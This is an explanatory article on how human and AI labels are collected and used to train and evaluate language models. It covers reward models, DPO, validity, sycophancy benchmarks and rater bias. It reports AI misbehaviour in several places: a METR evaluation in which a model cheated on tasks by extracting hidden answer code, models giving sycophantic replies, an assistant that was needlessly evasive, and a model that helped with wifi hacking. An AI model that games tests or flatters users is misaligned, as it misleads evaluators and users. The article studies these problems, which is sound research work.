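# How far human and AI labels can be trusted in training and testing aligned AI

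## What alignment labels are and how they are used

An alignment label is a recorded judgment about how an AI system behaved on one occasion, for example that one reply was better than another or that a reply contained dangerous advice. The companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect these labels in bulk. They train a model on them so that it gives more replies of the preferred kind, and they use labels to grade the finished model and support claims that it is helpful, honest or safe.

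Language models need alignment training because developers first train them to predict the next word of text from the internet, which is a different skill from doing what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) addresses this mismatch by introducing InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. The model was meant to be helpful, honest and harmless. A program can count the words in a reply but can't measure how helpful it is, so a person or another model has to judge that.

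### Five labels for one question

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot, "My six-year-old has had a cough and a fever since yesterday. Does she need a doctor?" *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes an emergency physician who trains chatbots on questions like this. Consider two invented replies. Reply A says the child has a virus and doesn't need a doctor, and recommends aspirin. Reply B reassures the parent that most such fevers pass within days, lists signs that call for a doctor at once (laboured breathing, unusual drowsiness, refusing to drink), and advises phoning the doctor if the fever lasts more than three days. Aspirin can cause a rare but serious illness in children with viral infections, so reply A is worse than most parents would realise.

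| Kind of label | What goes on record |
|---|---|
| Preference pair | B is better than A |
| Numerical rating | A: 2 out of 7. B: 6 out of 7 |
| Rubric grade | Lists the warning signs (A no, B yes); recommends no medicine unsafe for a child (A no, B yes); gives a point at which to seek help later (A no, B yes); asks how high the fever is (A no, B no). A: 0 of 4. B: 3 of 4 |
| Safety category | A: harmful advice. B: no violation |
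| Written correction | A new version of reply A, with a warning against aspirin and the danger signs added |

The preference pair holds the least information because it doesn't record how much better B is, or whether either reply is any good. If both had recommended aspirin, the rater would still have had to pick one. Developers like preference pairs anyway because, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes, comparisons are often easier to collect than expertly written answers. A rating also records how good a reply is on its own, provided that raters roughly agree on what a 5 means.

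*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) separates preference feedback, which compares replies, from rule-violation feedback, which records how far a reply breaks a written rule. Safety categories fall under rule-violation feedback and work best when they are narrow. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked raters to mark whether a reply was "potentially harmful", but stopped because raters had to speculate too much about how someone would use the text. The raters instead answered eleven yes/no questions, including whether the reply gave harmful advice, denigrated a protected class or contained violent content.

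The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reports in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") that models can learn programming by trial and error because a computer can check whether code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy. AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write rubrics, which describe what good work consists of. One contractor in the report joined several hundred people who spent hours on each task, writing a sample question, an ideal answer, and a detailed list of criteria for that answer.

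A written correction holds the most information because it contains the better behaviour itself. An AI model can also write the correction. In an example from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model named an app that could do it. The researchers then prompted the same model to criticise and rewrite its reply, and the new version advised against the hacking on privacy and legal grounds. They trained the next model on rewritten replies like this one.

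### Who produces the labels

Labels come from raters, from model judges, or from the two together, and developers took up these sources in roughly that order.

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data company. They chose the contractors with a screening test, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The training data had about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations of the right behaviour and 33,000 prompts with rankings of the model's replies. The researchers acknowledged that the model followed the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and themselves, rather than any wider notion of human values.

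At the end of the same year, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used human labels for helpfulness but a model's labels for harmlessness. They wrote around ten principles, a "constitution", and gave the model multiple-choice questions asking which of two replies to a harmful prompt was better according to a given principle. The model's answers became the preference labels. The researchers had first tested models' judgment on 438 pairs for which they had chosen the right answers themselves. Extrapolating the trend across model sizes suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would rival a system trained on several hundred thousand human labels. OpenAI took a related step with GPT-4. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models*, classifiers built on GPT-4 itself judged whether its replies broke a set of human-written rules, and training rewarded the model accordingly.

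Both companies have continued to use human labellers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, its July 2026 model, lists three tasks for crowd workers, "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", alongside training data that other models generated. The paragraph on crowd workers gives no number of workers or labels. Leaked documents provide more detail about OpenAI. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, found hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what they think the user wanted, and then rate and criticise several candidate replies. Specialists now work on labelling as well as generalists. According to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, the staffing firm Mercor, whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025 and caught some of them using AI to critique the AI. Gold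 reports that Mercor's experts grade replies against rubrics that they write after consulting colleagues in their field. A developer can also have experts write a rubric once and use a model judge to apply it to any number of replies, though the judge makes mistakes of its own.

### From preference pairs to a trained system

A developer can train a model to imitate a written correction. Training on a preference pair requires a more complex method, because the label "B is better than A" does not specify what the model should write.

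Ouyang and colleagues showed contractors between four and nine replies to one prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of $K$ replies contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four replies yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. Those 36 pairs are not separate pieces of evidence, because they all come from one ranking. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the model they trained overfitted after a single pass, meaning that it fitted the quirks of its examples instead of learning general patterns. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step. The amount of evidence in a dataset of a million preference pairs therefore depends on how many rankings the pairs came from.

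The next step turns pairs into scores. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula for paired comparisons. It gives each reply a score $r$, and makes the probability that a rater prefers A to B depend only on the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If A and B have equal scores, raters should choose B 50% of the time. If B scores one point higher, they should choose it about 73% of the time, rising to 88% for two points and 95% for three.

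Nobody observes the scores, so the developer trains a second neural network, the reward model, to estimate them. It takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{other}})$. If B's score is one point higher than A's, the penalty is 0.31 when the label favours B and 1.31 when it favours A. In the second case, training moves the two scores closer together.

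Under the formula, adding the same amount to the score of every reply to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged, so preference pairs alone cannot establish that a reply to one prompt is better than a reply to another. The formula also turns a 73 to 27 split between two replies into a one-point gap in score, whether all the raters were slightly unsure or about a quarter of them were certain of the opposite view.

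Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict which reply a person will prefer. They divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the labels from four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models picked the preferred reply 72.4% of the time for contractors whose labels they had trained on and 69.6% of the time for the others. Two contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the models predicted a contractor's choice nearly as well as another contractor would.

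In the last step the reward model takes over from the raters. The language model writes replies to fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores the replies, and reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, makes high-scoring replies more likely. The objective has a brake built in:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

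Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a reply, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model at the start of training. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi$ differs from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how large the penalty for that difference is. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only for replies that resemble the ones raters compared, and a high score for a very different reply may be meaningless.

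Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the known formula for the best solution to the objective above and rearranged it to express the reward in terms of the trained model itself, as $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences between replies to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and the developer can replace the reward scores in the penalty with the log-ratios. Training then makes the preferred reply more probable and the other less so, with the strongest push on pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. The practical motive, according to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), is that reliable reward models are hard to train and a bad one can greatly harm the result. DPO still depends on the Bradley–Terry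 assumption and on the labels, and a wrongly labelled pair affects the trained model directly, without an intermediate stage where someone might notice the error.

### From grades to a published result

Testing uses the same kinds of label as training, but simpler arithmetic. The developer picks test prompts, collects replies, has raters or model judges grade them, and reports a rate or a ranking. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to its predecessor, GPT-3, in 85% of comparisons (±3 points), and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, the share of replies with made-up information fell from 41% for GPT-3 to 21% for InstructGPT. Bai and colleagues ranked several models by Elo score, the chess rating system, which uses the same logistic curve as Bradley–Terry. Again, only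 the differences between scores are meaningful.

Most current safety figures are rates. The main measure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's reply and actions comply with the company's safety policies. OpenAI built the test from conversations that its earlier models had handled badly, so the rate does not estimate how often things go wrong in ordinary use. The company also warns against comparing the rate with figures in older system cards, because policies, graders and datasets have changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 compares that model with Opus 5 in the same document. Opus 5.5 has a slightly lower harmless response rate on single requests, mainly because of questions about illegal substances.

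The instructions given to raters can change how often they prefer a model's replies, so a preference result is incomplete without those instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to put helpfulness first during training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Bai and colleagues told theirs to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, and they say this is why a model with harmlessness training did not score further ahead of one without it.

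### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently an item gets the same label when the same rater or another one labels it again. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call this quite high for so complex a task, and it is close to the 73% agreement among researchers in earlier work on summaries. Two people choosing at random between two options would agree half the time. Working conditions also affect reliability. A contractor on one expert platform told bianet, a Turkish news site, that rubrics shifted constantly and team leaders rarely answered questions. When a rubric changes, even a careful rater can give the same reply two different grades.

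Validity is how far the labels support the interpretation and use that someone makes of them. Reliable labels are not necessarily valid. Suppose that reply A in the example of the feverish child is now written in warm, orderly prose but still includes the aspirin. A developer asks ten parents without medical training which reply gives the more accurate advice. Nine choose A, and the same nine choose it again a week later. The labels are highly reliable but worthless as a measure of medical accuracy, because the parents responded to the tone and knew nothing about aspirin. Asking ninety more parents would only make the wrong answer seem more certain. The fault lies in how the developer uses the labels, since they might be valid as a measure of which reply parents find reassuring.

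Something similar happened at Anthropic, where Bai and colleagues traced their earlier assistant's evasiveness to its human labels, in which crowd workers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. After one objectionable question, the assistant could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. The researchers note that an assistant that answers everything with "I don't know" is harmless in a narrow sense, but they had wanted one that engages with the user and explains its refusal.

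Honesty is harder to label, because a rater would have to compare the model's reply with what the model believes, and Ouyang and colleagues saw no way to find that out. Before any labelling began, they therefore replaced honesty with truthfulness, meaning whether the model's statements are true of the world. They acknowledged that their tests captured only a small part of truthfulness. A model that misleads users by choosing which true statements to make would still pass a test of truthfulness.

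## Deciding what a label should measure

Most labelling projects substitute one quality for another, as when truthfulness stands in for honesty, because raters can rarely observe the quality the developer cares about. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) call that quality the construct, and the procedure that stands in for it the operationalisation. One of their examples is software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, and used the cost of care as a proxy. Black patients made up only 18% of the patients that one such model picked. Even perfectly accurate cost records would have understated their needs, because Black patients had less access to care and so had cost less than white patients with similar needs.

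### Working back from the claim

It helps to start from the claim the developer hopes to publish, such as "the model is not sycophantic", and work back to a question a rater can answer. Sycophancy loosely means telling users what they want to hear, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after public concern about the model's sycophancy. The developer has to decide what the word covers (the construct), what raters can see in a reply that counts as evidence (the criteria), how to word the instruction, and which answers to allow.

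Researchers disagree about what sycophancy is. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a failure of judgement, in which the model drops a well-supported position because the user insists, or gives praise and blame that the facts don't justify. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as excessive preservation of the user's "face", the positive self-image that a person tries to maintain in company. Its test, ELEPHANT, uses a model judge to look for behaviours such as reassurance, hedging and acceptance of the user's framing. The table shows what each definition would mean for a rater, using instructions invented for illustration.

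| Step | Sycophancy as bent judgement | Sycophancy as protecting face |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model is not sycophantic | The model is not sycophantic |
| Construct | Conclusions follow the user's wishes instead of the evidence | The reply protects the user's self-image more than it should |
| Criteria | Gives way without new evidence; praises or blames beyond the known facts | Reassures the user; hedges; accepts the user's framing |
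| Instruction | "Does the reply conclude anything that the user's account doesn't support?" | "Does the reply validate the user's feelings?" |
| Answer format | Yes, no or cannot judge | Yes or no for each behaviour, then a comparison with human replies |

In one exchange from Pulipaka and colleagues' experiments, a recruiter asked whether it was wrong to have told a candidate that he was a shoo-in, then hired other people and stopped answering him. The model replied that the recruiter was in an awkward spot and that the situation must feel awful, but also that the promise had done real harm and that the recruiter should own up to the candidate. ELEPHANT's scorer for emotional validation flagged the reply as sycophantic, while Pulipaka and colleagues' own model judge cleared it. Both labels are defensible. The sympathetic opening is a reason to flag the reply if the concern is that chatbots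 will make people emotionally dependent, but not if the concern is that they will endorse bad conduct.

Part of this disagreement arose when the definitions were turned into instructions. Cheng and colleagues object to empathy "without critique", and the reply to the recruiter contained plenty of critique. But according to Pulipaka and colleagues, the scorer flags any acknowledgement of feelings. Cheng and colleagues address excess by comparing rates. Across eight models, 76% of replies to personal questions contained emotional validation, against 22% of human replies. This supports the claim that models reassure people far more often than humans do, but it can't show that a particular reply was excessive. A developer who used the flags to train a model would be relying on each flagged reply being excessive.

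Pulipaka and colleagues tested the problem with 50 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair had the same warm opening and the same reasoning, but one reached the conclusion that the facts supported and the other sided with the user. ELEPHANT's validation scorer flagged 100% of the sound replies and 96% of the flattering ones. Its scorer for accepted framing did better, at 10% and 88%, but in a second experiment with more varied styles it flagged between 70% and 96% of replies in every style, sound or not. The researchers' own judge flagged none of the sound replies in the 50 pairs and 96% of the flattering ones. The test wasn't independent of their judge, because they had a model write the replies to differ in exactly what the judge scores, and they don't claim that its scores are ground truth. The results do show that ELEPHANT and their judge measure different things.

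A stricter definition can't be used to label the recruiter's case. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim is false, the model repeats it, and the model gives the right answer when asked neutrally. The last condition keeps ignorance from being counted as flattery, but the test requires a known correct answer, and there isn't one for how to treat a job candidate. A developer who uses this definition can therefore make claims about sycophancy on factual questions but not in personal advice.

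The claim should also state how the test provokes the behaviour. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that sycophancy benchmarks each fix the number of turns, the wording of the user's pushback, and whether the user names an answer, then treat these choices as incidental. Yet earlier researchers had found that phrasing the user's view as a question instead of an assertion substantially changes the measured rate of sycophancy. "The model is not sycophantic" might therefore be narrowed to "when a user repeats a false factual claim up to five times without new evidence, the model keeps its correct answer in 95% of conversations". Readers can tell what would refute the narrower claim.

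### Evidence that the label fits the construct

Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of validity. They stress that validity is a matter of degree and that a developer has to argue for it with several kinds of evidence.

A set of criteria has content validity if it includes everything that belongs to the construct and nothing that doesn't. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail how they chose their criteria. They drew on research and five dictionaries to write 30 statements about a chatbot's behaviour, such as "Showed excessive flattery", and had people rate conversations against them. Over three studies with 877 participants, they cut the list to eight statements in three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. They dropped the statements about authenticity because these gave erratic statistical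 results. This made the scale more stable, but it no longer covers insincerity, which two of the five dictionaries include in their definitions.

Labels should also agree with other measures of the same construct. Cheng and colleagues found Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash the least sycophantic of the models they tested, but it was the most sycophantic of those tested on an earlier benchmark of factual pushback. A developer could quote whichever result was more favorable. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) lists five ways researchers measure sycophancy and warns that their differing conceptions of it limit comparison between studies. Measures that agree may still share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of two tools for predicting reoffending that both count arrests. Their scores would match, but both would miss every crime that led to no arrest.

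We should also check whether labels track something they shouldn't. Rehani and colleagues found that people who rated a chatbot as more sycophantic also consistently rated it as more empathetic. Warmth and sycophancy may go together in chatbots, or raters may be unable to tell them apart. Pulipaka and colleagues deal with this by scoring the two separately, with seven rules for sycophancy and three for whether the reply accurately acknowledges the user's feelings and respects the user's choices.

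A label has predictive validity if it predicts outcomes beyond the labelling task. In the healthcare case, researchers compared predicted costs with patients' health and found that Black and white patients with the same predicted cost were not equally healthy. A sycophancy label would gain support if people who received flagged replies later made worse decisions, such as refusing to apologise when they were at fault.

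Finally, the consequences of using the labels matter. Pulipaka and colleagues tested how a model would sound if it did everything possible to avoid ELEPHANT's flags. They prompted a model to use commands, offer no sympathy and challenge the user's premise, and collected 200 replies. ELEPHANT's validation scorer flagged only 2.5% of the replies, and only 6.5% failed the researchers' own sycophancy measure, but 56.5% failed their separate measure of whether the reply acknowledged the person. One user had found affectionate emails belonging to a fiancée's father, who had just died. The reply told the user to stop reading private correspondence and didn't mention the death. Because the researchers prompted this behaviour rather than training it, the experiment shows that the flags permit it, not that training on them would produce it.

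Developers often skip this work. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Of these, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. The definitions in alignment benchmarks were often contested, and the reviewers give harmlessness as an example. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks presented any evidence of validity, even by a loose standard that counted the mere suggestion that a design captured users' intentions better. These percentages come from the reviewers' own labels, which were not especially reliable. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

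Bean and colleagues recommend that a developer write a precise definition, state what it leaves out, and measure its components separately. When people don't agree on a definition, they suggest saying what does not count. For sycophancy, a line such as "acknowledging a feeling is not in itself sycophantic" would have settled the recruiter's case before a rater saw it.

### Choosing the answer format

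People's preferences can reverse depending on whether they rate options separately or choose between them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recall psychological experiments from 1971 in which people chose A over B but gave B the higher rating. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), in which three people judged each item and explained their judgments, found pairs of chatbot replies where the ratings favored one reply and the rankings favored the other. In one case, people comparing two replies objected that the one they rejected was "a bit unnatural". A direct comparison draws attention to such differences, which someone rating a single reply may never consider.

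Ratings are also hard to compare because people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, one rater's average score on a five-point scale was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of scores at the extremes ranged from 10% to 81% across raters. A 4 from a generous rater may therefore reflect a lower opinion than a 3 from a strict one. Raters' rankings agreed more closely when the raters compared items in pairs, but judging whether an item meets an absolute standard still requires a rating or a rubric.

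Rubrics break a vague quality into checkable parts, but scoring answers with one can be less accurate than comparing them directly. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted a model to write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", and asked 51 lawyers to judge them. Each lawyer alternated between scoring answers against an expert's rubric on one task and choosing between pairs of answers on the next. The pairwise choices matched the intended order 66.9% of the time and the rubric scores 54.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

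That gap looked far larger when the researchers combined all the judgments on each task. The correlation with the intended order was then 0.908 for pairwise choice and 0.150 for rubrics. Each pair of quality levels on a task had about 17 judgments. If these were independent and equally accurate, a majority vote would be right about 93% of the time at the pairwise rate but only 64% at the rubric rate. Pooling amplifies a small advantage in individual judgments, and it would amplify a small shared bias in the same way.

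The comparisons were probably somewhat biased towards longer answers. The better answers tended to be longer, and a comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for a rubric score, fast enough to suggest shortcuts. To test for this bias, Yang and colleagues reversed which answer was longer in 300 comparisons, and estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the advantage over chance. If that share held throughout, the pairwise figure without the effect of length would be roughly 56%, hardly better than the rubrics. But thorough legal work takes space, so some of the preference for length may have been a preference for quality.

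The rubrics may also have measured qualities other than the ones the researchers varied, which were depth, nuance and willingness to take a position. Those are hard to turn into a checklist. About three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties, so most criteria did not separate the better answers from the worse ones. The result is evidence against using these rubrics to rank these answers. Unlike a pairwise choice, a rubric can still show which part of an answer failed.

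Label accuracy depends heavily on the quality of the rubric. *RubricBench* (2026) reports that two people labelling 100 preference pairs were right 92.0% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61.0% with model-generated ones. The study is small, but the drop is large, and it came from changing the rubrics rather than the raters.

A developer also has to decide whether to let raters answer "tie" and whether to let them answer "cannot judge". "Tie" means that the rater has compared the replies and found them equally good. "Cannot judge" means that the rater doesn't know, like a parent who has never heard that aspirin can harm a feverish child. If raters are offered only "tie", they will use it for both, and if they are offered neither, they will guess. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey answers shift dramatically when people may say "I don't know". But raters can also use these options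 to avoid hard work. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, each rater's share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and raters who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus.

The developer must then decide how to count ties. Suppose raters prefer the new model in 40 of 100 comparisons, prefer the old one in 30, and call the other 30 ties. The new model's win rate is 40% if only outright wins count, 55% if a tie counts as half a win, and 57% if the developer drops the ties. All three are correct, so readers need to know how the developer counted ties.

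### When raters read the same word differently

Even a good format fails if the instruction depends on a word that raters understand differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Psychologists call this measurement non-invariance, meaning that the same question measures different constructs in different people.

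Suppose ten raters compare two replies to the parent of the feverish child. One explains at length what causes fevers, and the other says in two sentences what to watch for and who to phone. Seven raters take "helpful" to mean informative and choose the long reply, while three take it to mean actionable and choose the short one. A week later, all ten give the same answers. A reward model trained on these labels would favour the long reply, but if seven raters had taken "helpful" to mean actionable, it would favour the short one. Either way, the model would have learned which reading was more common among the raters the developer happened to hire.

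Repeating questions identifies raters who answer inconsistently, but everyone in this example answers consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria, and using a statistical check called differential item functioning, which looks for questions that otherwise comparable people answer differently depending on their group. Splitting the question is a test that takes less work. If the developer asks which reply is more informative and which is easier to act on, all ten raters may give the same two answers, which would suggest that they had disagreed about the meaning of a word. If they still disagree, or disagree about which quality matters more for a worried parent, they have different values, and rewording the question won't change that.

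### Deciding how awkward cases count

The last part of a definition is the rule for cases that fit neither answer, and it can matter more than all the other parts. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, needed such a rule in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR reports a "50% time horizon", which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. To calculate it, METR has to label each attempt a success or a failure. But the model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same setup. On one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three different rules for labelling attempts that involved cheating.

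| Label for a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The model and its attempts were the same in all three rows, yet the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Each scoring rule suits a different claim. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieves without cheating, although it may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success measures whether the model can get a passing grade by any means. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

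METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals on software and research tasks. It also believes prompts and the exact wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats, so an unclear instruction to the model can change the labels before anyone decides how to count them.

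## Choosing raters who can judge the work

After defining a label, the developer needs to decide whose judgment it should represent, and then check that those people can tell a good reply from a bad one. A paediatrician knows that aspirin is dangerous for a feverish child, which a parent may not, but can only guess which reply parents would find reassuring.

### Whose judgment the labels represent

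Developers have often relied on convenience samples, meaning whoever was easy to hire, such as the roughly 40 contractors used for InstructGPT. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that an early Anthropic dataset of 169,352 comparisons came from 115 people, about 1,500 each. A group like this can apply a written rule, such as checking whether a reply includes a phone number, because the right answer doesn't depend on who the rater is. It can also reveal that people disagree, but not how common a view is among the public or a product's users, because the raters may differ from them in ways that nobody measured.

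Two large projects tried to widen the pool of raters. For the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants described their backgrounds and values in a survey, then held about six conversations with AI models: two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values, and two on something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidance on what a good answer was, because they wanted people's own opinions. Participants chose their own prompts, so PRISM has few ratings of the same reply by different people.

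The models' ranking depended on who rated them. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than overall, and Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of these shifts could be noise, since even random samples of 100 participants disagreed about which of the top ten models was best.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated what would happen if a small group chose one model for everybody. They drew groups of 10 to 100 people from the census-matched British and American samples, let each group pick the model it rated highest, and checked how the rest of the sample had rated that model. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that others disliked. In the American sample, groups of 100 men picked worse models for everyone else than mixed groups did. Groups of 100 white people picked models with a higher average rating across the whole population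 than mixed groups did, but non-white participants were worse off. No model pleased a majority, and the most popular one in the American sample won only 45% of its comparisons with other models.

The second project is Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues built at Meta. They hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who made 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. They also had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people in the same countries. Each respondent saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four replies to each, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Opinion varied widely within every country. But when 21 AI models answered the same prompts in English, the values in their replies matched only 41% of people's preferences.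 That figure is approximate because an AI judge classified the replies, and it was 80% to 91% accurate on examples whose values the researchers already knew.

Diverse raters are little help if all the replies they compare are alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but raters can't express the first preference if every reply is secular. When the researchers sampled four replies from a model in the usual way, the set included one with traditional values 15% of the time on average. When they asked for four replies that "represent diverse values", this rose to 60%. They used the second method to produce the replies for Community Alignment.

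### Why quotas don't make a sample representative

Both projects used demographic quotas, which set how many people to recruit from each group. Kirk and colleagues based the quotas for their British and American samples on census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, but the samples still differed somewhat from the census. PRISM as a whole leans white, Western and educated, and includes only English speakers. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a competing dataset, criticises PRISM for its extreme skew towards Western countries. Zhang and colleagues balanced 2,215 of their raters on the same three traits, but reserved the word "representative" for the YouGov survey, which also matched people on education and region.

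Raters can resemble a country's population in some ways and still have different preferences from it. Suppose half of a country's adults went to university, and 70% of graduates prefer a blunt reply to a gentle one, compared with 40% of everyone else. Nationally, 55% of adults then prefer the blunt reply. Suppose also that the workers on a labelling website match the country perfectly on age, gender and ethnicity, but 80% of them are graduates. About 64% of them will prefer the blunt reply, and hiring more of them won't bring that figure closer to 55%.

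The developer can correct this by giving non-graduates' answers more weight if it recorded raters' education, but it can't correct for traits it didn't record. People who sign up to rate chatbots may like chatbots more than other people do, and 84% of PRISM's participants had used a language model before. Even the YouGov survey matched people on at most five traits. Religion wasn't one of them, although the survey asked people to choose between religious and secular replies.

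Quotas also leave minorities with very few raters. A sample of 300 that matched the population would contain 30 people from a group that makes up a tenth of it. If half of them preferred a reply, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points. A developer who needs to know what that group thinks should recruit more of its members than their share of the population, then give each of them less weight in the overall figure.

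A census may also describe the wrong population. The relevant people for a homework helper in Brazil are the pupils and teachers there, but a perfectly representative sample of Brazilian adults would mostly contain people who will never use it.

### What raters notice when they can't check the facts

A rater who can't tell whether a reply is true still has to rate it, and may go by how confident or polished it sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had five early chatbots write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound cautious and uncertain in some cases and authoritative in others. Crowd workers from Prolific marked the errors in each reply, and the researchers checked 300 replies themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out replies in which the model refused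 to answer.

| Style of reply | Crowd workers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers found the fewest errors in the assertive replies, where the researchers found the most. The experiment also varied the complexity of the language, making five styles in all, and the researchers probably checked only about 60 replies in each. That is too few to establish that assertive replies contained more errors than cautious ones. The researchers also admit that their own labels weren't strictly unbiased. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large to be due to chance.

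General impressions also influenced the workers' judgments. In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues included some replies a model had written to a different prompt. The workers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the prompt. They seem to have decided the replies were bad and then found fault with everything about them.

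A separate group rated overall quality from 1 to 5. Factual errors lowered these scores much less than refusals did. Assertive replies tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.68, although this could partly be because good replies sound more assertive. Raters also preferred longer replies, up to the point where the text became repetitive. The models in these experiments are obsolete, so their error rates don't apply to current systems, but there is little reason to think that people now judge replies more critically.

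People also give higher ratings to a reply that takes their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), who include most of the researchers behind the ELEPHANT sycophancy test, ran two experiments on this for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In the first, they asked 804 people to imagine themselves as the poster in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum. The forum had decided against the poster in all four. Each participant read an AI reply that either supported the poster or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

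| Change when the AI took the user's side | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the reply | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |
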